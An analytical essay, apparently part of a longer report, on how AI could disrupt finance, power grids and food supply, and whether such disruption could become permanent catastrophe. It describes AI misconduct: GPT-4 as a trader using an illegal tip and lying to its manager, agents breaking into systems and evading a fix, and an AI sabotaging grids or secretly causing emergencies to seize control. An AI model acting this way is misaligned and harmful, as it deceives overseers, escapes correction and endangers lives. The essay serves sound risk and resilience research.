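An AI may not need to break into a system that an organisation has already put it in charge of. The risk depends partly on whether the AI only advises a person, for example by giving a forecast, or acts itself, for example by placing an order or blocking a payment. Many surveys don't separate the two, but a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority did. Three-quarters of the firms used AI, and 55% of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey predates the AI agents of 2026, so the fully autonomous share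 is probably higher now.

Computer programs have placed most orders for American shares for years, but many follow fixed rules, as the selling program in the 2010 crash did. The International Monetary Fund found in 2024 that AI featured in more than half of patent applications for algorithmic trading each year since 2020, up from 19% in 2017. Patent applications show what firms are working on but don't measure how much money AI controls. The same analysis found that AI-driven exchange-traded funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds took more than a year.

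Card payments already depend on AI fraud scores, which help decide within a fraction of a second whether a payment goes through. Mastercard says its fraud-detection system scores well over 100 billion transactions a year. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard introduced ways for AI agents to pay on a customer's behalf. High-value systems such as CHAPS, by contrast, settle payments by fixed rules.

C.H. Robinson, a large American freight broker, said in 2025 that its AI agents had carried out more than three million shipping tasks, including price quotes and order processing. The company handles around 37 million shipments a year, and one shipment can involve many tasks, so the agents did only a small part of the work. A very small number of driverless lorries began commercial trips in Texas the same year.

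Grid operators use AI mainly to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. People still run the control rooms, backed by automatic protection that is much older than modern AI. In electricity markets, however, software decides on its own when many large batteries buy and sell power.

In these examples, AI mostly makes small decisions that are easy to correct. One wrongly declined card payment is a nuisance, but a fraud system that declined every payment would look to shoppers like a payments outage. If the card company had kept simpler rules ready, it could go back to them and accept more fraud for a few days. AI agents that quote prices for lorry shipments are harder to replace if the company has let go of the staff who used to set those prices.

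### Data centres that switch off together

AI also affects the grid through the electricity it uses. On 10 July 2024, data centres in northern Virginia stopped drawing about 1,500 megawatts from the grid within 82 seconds. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, found that a fault on a high-voltage line, and repeated automatic attempts to put the line back in service, had caused six brief dips in voltage. Data centres switched to backup power to protect their computers. Some had equipment that counted the dips and, after three in a minute, kept the centre on backup until someone reconnected it by hand.

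Each data centre's precaution was sensible, but many took it at once. A sudden loss of demand pushes up frequency and voltage because generators are still producing the power. In Virginia the rise was small, and operators brought the voltage back down. Excess voltage also brought down the Spanish grid nine months later, although data centres did not cause that blackout.

Virginia belongs to a grid that covers most of eastern North America and can absorb a large shock. The Texas grid is smaller and mostly separate from its neighbours. Its operator has estimated that suddenly losing more than about 2,600 megawatts of demand could push frequency beyond a safe level. Data centres can also change their demand quickly without any fault on the grid. A 2025 NERC paper on large loads describes a data centre whose demand fell from about 450 to 40 megawatts in 36 seconds.

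This exposure exists without a misaligned AI, and it would give one little leverage. An AI that threatened to make data centres disconnect from the grid would be threatening the kind of computer it runs on. Grid operators can also reduce the danger by requiring data centres to stay connected through short voltage dips and to change their demand gradually. The size of these loads also gives governments a reason to control them. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires large new users to let the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency, which could also help against an AI running in a known data centre.

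### What financial authorities fear

Financial authorities worry about AI-enabled disruption mainly because of what people might do with AI. The IMF (2026) warned in May that AI-enabled cyberattacks could shock the whole economy. Many banks use the same software and suppliers, so one flaw could expose them all at once. Payments might then fail, banks might run short of cash, and some might have to sell assets at any price. Finance also shares digital systems with energy and telecoms, so an attack could spread between sectors.

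The IMF thought the danger was limited for the time being because the most capable AI was not widely available and specialised financial software was harder to attack than open-source software. It expected both protections to erode quickly. The first already has to some extent, since the agent in the European telecoms attack ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In a June IMF note, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) worry less about new types of attack than about the speed and breadth of familiar ones. Attack and defence could both move faster than people can respond.

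The Bank of England was running simulations by April, partly to study whether AI trading agents would herd, meaning that they all buy or sell together, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Members of Parliament had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened, which it denied. In a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that financial rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person approve every action was unlikely to be realistic, as Euronext reported.

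Breeden asked whether markets need a switch that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The circuit breakers introduced after 2010 respond to falling prices. A switch aimed at faulty AI might work earlier, before prices had fallen far, but someone would have to decide quickly that the models, rather than the news, were at fault. The switch would also give an AI a new way to close markets, by behaving badly enough to make officials use it. Such a closure would be costly but would give the AI little leverage, provided officials could exclude the faulty models and reopen markets soon afterwards.

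Another idea in the speech, "enhanced recovery", would do more to reduce an AI's leverage. The Bank is considering this arrangement, in which one bank could take over another's basic functions during a disruption. A second bank with usable copies of the disrupted bank's records could make its payments, which emergency loans from a central bank can't do. An AI that had locked the first bank's systems would then gain less by offering to unlock them, unless it had also damaged the copies.

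Breeden was most immediately worried about AI's growing skill at cyberattacks, according to Central Banking's *Agentic AI’s ‘step change’ poses systemic cyber risks*. She was also concerned that trading agents might respond to the same trigger in similar ways and make a bad day in the markets worse, as FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reported. Both risks could arise from AI that has no goals of its own.

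The European Systemic Risk Board monitors risks across the EU's financial system. In 2025, its scientific advisers published *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, which explains how AI could amplify old weaknesses in finance through its speed, through reliance on similar models and a few suppliers, and through people's excessive trust in it. The advisers also list deliberate misuse and AI's opacity among their concerns.

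### Trading AIs in a crisis

Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann deal more directly with misaligned AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises*, first released in 2024, alongside misuse, over-reliance and dependence on a few suppliers. A firm might tell an AI to make as much money as it can within the law, but the AI may find that breaking the law pays better. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trader, used an illegal tip and then lied about it to its manager. Fines and prison don't deter a program in the same way they deter human traders.

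In their account of crises, banks maximise profit on almost every day but try to survive on the rare day when things go badly wrong. On that day, each must decide whether to keep its investments or sell before the others do. Suppose two funds hold the same asset (the numbers here are invented). If both keep it, each ends up with $100 million. If only one sells, the seller gets $90 million and the other is left with $50 million. If both sell, each gets $60 million. A fund does better by holding only if it is more than 50% sure that the other will hold too. If bad news lowers both funds' confidence from 60% to 40%, both sell, and each ends up with $40 million less than if both had held, even if the asset is as sound as before.

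People might take days to reach that decision, while AIs could do it in minutes. AIs trained on similar data would also be more likely to decide the same way. That can help, because if they all judge a shock to be minor, they all hold and nothing happens. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to make ordinary days calmer and crises more severe.

A crisis this fast, like the fictional cascade of July 2028, would cause great harm but be a poor bargaining tool. Danielsson and Uthemann want central banks to have their own AI systems, connected to those of private firms, and to lend automatically under conditions agreed in advance. Such lending could stop a panic among sound banks before anyone had to negotiate. But a trading AI might learn what triggers the lending and provoke a small panic to profit from the rescue.

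### Whether defenders gain as much

AI that can find a weakness for an attacker can also find it for the owner, who can then repair it. Good experimental evidence for this comes from the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Seven teams' systems searched widely used software for flaws that the organisers had planted. Together they found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and repaired 43, and they also found 18 real flaws already in the software. The average task cost about $152, slightly less than a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest simulated network.

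Defenders also have advantages outside the laboratory. They own the systems and can take their time searching their own records. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing what it described as billions of agent runs, far more than people could have read. AISI ended all its test runs within an hour of its security alert.

But victims gain from AI only if they use it, and many of the organisations in these incidents had not noticed the intruders. Security updates can also help attackers when some users are slow to install them. The Russian-speaking hackers' agents compared software before and after updates to find the flaws that had been fixed. AI may therefore make a bank safer if it updates its systems within hours, but a heating plant that can stop its equipment only once a year may become even more vulnerable.

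## Whether disruption could become lasting catastrophe

A disruption might force a concession within weeks. It would have to last much longer and spread much further to kill a large part of humanity or permanently end human control.

### From severe harm to permanent loss

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes severe harm from three permanent endpoints. Extinction means no humans are alive. Irreversible collapse means people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means people may be numerous and even prosperous, but have lost their influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it. A disaster that leaves a country in ruins for ten years doesn't necessarily lead to any of these, because permanence requires some reason why people could never recover.

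The paper describes a series of barriers that could stop a misaligned AI before it reaches such an endpoint. Developers try to give the AI the right goals, test what it can do and restrict what it can reach. Companies and regulators can block its deployment, and people can intervene once it causes harm. If all of that fails, survivors may still preserve or rebuild what they need. In the Hugging Face break-in, several early barriers failed, but OpenAI could still intervene.

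The paper also separates the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of recovering from it:

chance of permanent loss = (chance of catastrophe × chance of not recovering) + chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe

Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, that people would have a 5% chance of never recovering from it, and that there is a 1% chance of people gradually losing control without any disaster. The total risk is 0.5% plus 1%, or 1.5%. Better preparation for recovery might cut the 5% to 1%, which would lower the total to 1.1% even if catastrophe were just as likely. The paper gives no estimates of its own, and it warns against treating the barriers as independent. For example, the same phone network might carry both the order to shut an AI down and the calls that organise relief.

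### Harms that make one another worse

Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that AI may cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth. Even if people could survive each harm alone, the harms may interact so that their total effect is much worse than the sum of the parts, and may amount to an existential catastrophe.

In Bales's account, the harms interact mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. Inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, as Covid did when it left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Wealthy people who can protect themselves have less reason to act, and disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what to do.

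Two disruptions at once can do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. If a city's hospitals can treat 100 extra patients a day, they can cope with a heatwave that brings 80 or a blackout that brings 80. If both happen at once, 60 people a day go untreated.

Bales claims only that this chain of events is plausible enough to study. He deliberately focuses on cases where AI's harms outweigh its benefits, and he acknowledges that harms can also offset one another, for instance if a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. He assumes that no AI has insatiable goals and that people can keep up with the pace of change. His model therefore does not cover an AI that sabotages an economy on purpose, although he thinks an AI takeover would be easier in a society already weakened by other crises.

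He acknowledges that the step from interacting harms to existential catastrophe is the most speculative part of his argument. A war in the Gulf, a wave of break-ins by AI agents and a breakdown of American air traffic control gave the idea a mild test in 2026, and forecasters still expected the world economy to grow. But these harms hardly competed for the same engineers or supplies, as simultaneous failures of power, fuel and communications would.

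### Months without power

Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's electricity grid on 20 September 2017. Crews needed more than 200 days to restore power to most residents, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*. The storm also interrupted water and sanitation for about half the population. A month later, only nine of the island's 68 hospitals had their power back. Dialysis clinics apparently ran short of generator fuel, clean water and working phones, and some had to bring in generators and filters from the mainland.

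The first official death toll from Hurricane Maria was 64. A study commissioned by the Puerto Rican government later put it at 2,975, and a review of several estimates arrived at 3,000 to 3,500, according to *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*. By these later estimates, the first count missed about 98% of the deaths. *Energy, Poverty, and Health in Climate Change* cites a higher estimate of 4,645 deaths, 9.5% of them due to a lack of electricity for breathing equipment. That total comes from a household survey and has a very wide margin of error.

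Puerto Rico had about 3.3 million people, so 2,975 deaths is about 900 per million. Households went an average of 84 days without power, which makes roughly ten deaths per million people per day of outage. The estimate by Konstantinoudis and Riou for Spain's much shorter blackout in 2025 implies a rate of about eight. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the Spanish estimate is very uncertain and some of the Puerto Rican deaths had nothing to do with electricity. Still, the comparison doesn't suggest that the daily death rate soared as the outage went on.

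Three months without power across the United States would kill about 300,000 people at a rate of ten deaths per million people a day. That would be one of the worst disasters in the country's history, but killing a tenth of the population at that rate would take 27 years. The rate would probably rise if supplies ran out, because a country in a worldwide blackout would not receive food, fuel and equipment from outside as Puerto Rico did.

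Cuba went through a much longer shortage in the 1990s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Cuba lost most of its subsidised fuel and much of its imported food. Farms ran short of diesel and fertiliser, and cities had long daily power cuts. In 2007, Manuel Franco and his colleagues reported in the American Journal of Epidemiology that average food intake had fallen from 2,899 to 1,863 calories a day. Nerve disease broke out, and the death rate among old people rose modestly. But the country avoided mass famine, and deaths from diabetes and heart disease later fell, probably because people had lost weight and were walking and cycling more.

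Cuba's government stayed in control throughout the shortage and rationed food. The shortage also developed over several years, which gave farmers time to switch from tractors to oxen. A sudden failure would allow much less time to adapt, so Cuba is better evidence that people can survive a long shortage than that they could survive the first month of a sudden one.

### What runs out first

People need some supplies within hours and can go without others for months. The figures for food reserves and farm diesel in the table come from Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*. The other figures are rough values for a rich country and vary a lot from place to place.

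| Need | What people could draw on | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|
| Tap water | Water already in raised tanks | About a day |
| Hospital care | Fuel for generators | One to several days |
| Food in shops | Stock on the shelves and in nearby depots | Several days |
| Dialysis | The patient's own body, without treatment | One to two weeks |
| Food for the whole population | World reserves | Four to seven months |
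| Farm machinery | World diesel stocks, if farms get all of them | A little over a year |

A city could go hungry within weeks, even with months of grain in silos elsewhere in the country, if lorries had no fuel and nobody could place orders. Failures can also prolong one another. Repair crews need phones to coordinate, so a phone outage would delay repairs, including those to the phone network.

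But the most urgent services need little electricity. Water and sewage systems typically use only a few per cent of a country's electricity. If officials could get fuel to the generators at waterworks, hospitals and food depots, they could prevent many of the early deaths long before they restored the whole grid. An AI trying to cause mass death would have to stop this emergency power as well as the grid.

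### Harvests without industry

Moersdorf and her co-authors estimated how a worldwide failure of electricity and industry would affect yields of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which provide 57% of the calories people eat. They divided the world's farmland into small squares and compared each crop's yields with the fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery that farmers use there, accounting for climate and soil. They then modelled yields without most of those inputs.

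In the first year, farmers still have diesel, but only about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides. Electric irrigation pumps have stopped. From the second year, the stocks of diesel, fertiliser and pesticides are gone, and farmers depend on working animals and their manure.

| Crop or region | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
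| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| North America and Oceania | About 30% | Almost 48% |
| Europe and South America | About 25% | About 44% |
| Asia | About 32% | About 32% |
| Africa | About 26% | About 26% |

The figures for Asia and Africa are averages over both periods, which differ little there. Farms that use few industrial inputs would lose less of their yield. In the most industrialised areas, such as Central Europe, yields could fall by up to 75%.

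These results suggest that an AI would probably have to keep industry down worldwide for more than a year before failing harvests, rather than failing deliveries, became the main cause of starvation. A 37% shortfall equals about four and a half months of normal supply, so reserves of four to seven months could in principle cover the first year. After that, the world would be short by another four to six months' supply every year, with little left in reserve. People could stretch supplies by eating the maize and soybeans that normally feed animals.

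The model is optimistic in some ways. It assumes that farmers can still get the remaining supplies and that food still reaches people, and it leaves out seed shortages and farmers' inexperience with older methods. An earlier study estimated that yields would fall by 60%. The statistics are also imperfect, since they imply that rice would grow better without pesticides.

*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) used the later-year yields to estimate the effect on trade and found that most countries would lose 25% to 50% of their food imports. Its model cuts each country's exports by the same percentage as its harvest, which may be too optimistic. If a country that harvests 100 million tonnes, eats 70 million and exports 30 million lost 30% of its harvest, the model would have it export 21 million tonnes. But the remaining harvest would be only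 the 70 million tonnes its people eat, so a government that fed them first would export nothing.

Emergency food production would help less in a long blackout than it might in other disasters, because the blackout would stop the factories it relies on, although it would leave the fields intact. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines whether the United States could start producing food without outdoor crops before its stocks ran out, but it assumes that infrastructure is otherwise undamaged. Moersdorf and her co-authors suggest simpler options, such as seaweed and protein extracted from leaves, but nobody has shown that these could feed billions of people.

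Storing several years' worth of food would be too expensive to be worthwhile, according to *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, and buying it would worsen hunger now. The same paper estimates that protecting the world's grids against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost roughly $100 billion, less than a twentieth of Apollo Research's $2.26 trillion estimate for its blackout scenario. Protection against cyberattacks would cost more, and neither would do much about an AI that operators had put in charge of the grid.

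Some places would do much better than others. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler et al., 2026) reviewed research on several kinds of global catastrophe and found no place resilient to all of them. Australia came closest, though it too would need trade and international cooperation. The review most often linked resilience to isolation, self-sufficiency, good government and decentralisation. These differences make extinction through economic disruption very hard to imagine, because an AI would have to defeat subsistence farmers and remote islanders as well as people in modern cities. Irreversible collapse is easier to imagine, but something would still have to prevent the survivors from ever rebuilding.

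### Breaking things faster than people repair them

Puerto Rico's outage ended because crews put up new lines and nobody tore them down. A capable AI might keep undoing repairs, or it might destroy enough large transformers to cause a very long blackout even if it never acted again, because they are slow to replace.

Without such damage, the AI would have to break the same services repeatedly. Suppose engineers need two days to restore a grid and the AI brings it down again immediately each time. To keep the power off for 90 days, the AI would have to cause 45 outages and keep its access through the 44 repairs between them. If it had a 90% chance of keeping its access through each repair, independently of the others, it would have about a 1% chance of lasting 90 days. For an even chance, it would need better than a 98% chance at each repair.

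The independence assumption overstates the engineers' chances if the AI has a hiding place they never think to search, because it might then survive every repair. But engineers also learn from each failure, which would make later repairs more thorough. A persistent AI also might not need to cause a total blackout, since power that failed unpredictably every other day could still ruin food and medicines.

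A campaign of this kind would also require the AI to keep its own computers running, either outside the affected area or on backup power, and to disrupt emergency generators and alternative suppliers about as fast as people brought them into use. To cause a global catastrophe, the AI would have to do this in many countries at once, because neighbours that still had power could send electricity, food and spare parts.

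Real incidents offer little evidence about such persistence. OpenAI's agents got around one repair, but they lost their advantage once the company noticed them. Even if an AI prepared an attack in secret, people would notice a national blackout that lasted for months. The AI might hide the cause for a while. Staff at the Polish heating plant blamed a contractor, for example, but that explanation would be hard to believe after repeated shutdowns.

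### Taking equipment offline

The simplest way to stop an AI from breaking repaired equipment is to disconnect the equipment from the network and run it by hand. Even a highly skilled AI can't then send it commands. Ukrainian distributors ran parts of their grid this way for months after the 2015 attack. In the example of 45 outages, the AI could no longer switch off any substation that had been disconnected from the network.

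A grid run by hand would be less efficient and would probably carry less power, but to prevent mass death it would only have to keep water, food, fuel and basic medical care available, not restore the whole economy. This is the best reason to think an AI would struggle to turn a severe disruption into a lasting catastrophe by cyberattack alone.

The argument is weaker where the equipment has no manual controls or too few people know how to use them. Crews at different sites also have to coordinate, and an AI that could imitate a manager's voice might send them false instructions. They could guard against this with couriers or agreed codes, though this would slow their work. Disconnecting equipment would not protect it from robots or from people the AI had persuaded to help. Some work, such as keeping a large bank's accounts, is also hard to do by hand.

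*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people may be able to switch a system off but find doing so too damaging because they have nothing to replace it with. Paper maps and trained crews could replace it, but a second AI system from the same company might fail along with the first.

### Losing control during a recovery

People could be permanently disempowered without a collapse, and a successful recovery might contribute to it. In a long emergency, officials would have to decide quickly where to send scarce fuel, generators and repair crews. An AI might do this better than exhausted officials, who might give it more authority each time it succeeded. If the AI had secretly caused the emergency, it could gain control of essential services this way without making a threat, and then let the outages stop.

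Bales describes a slower version without sabotage, in which companies and countries that delegate decisions to AI outcompete those that don't, until AI makes most of the decisions that shape society. People may then dislike the results but be unable to change them, because they have lost the necessary skills or because anyone who stops using AI falls behind.

People have lost control for good if they can't take it back in practice, even if they still have the formal authority to do so. A water company can test this by having its staff run the pumps for a day with the AI switched off. If they can't, the company has already lost some of its control, even if the AI has never done anything wrong.
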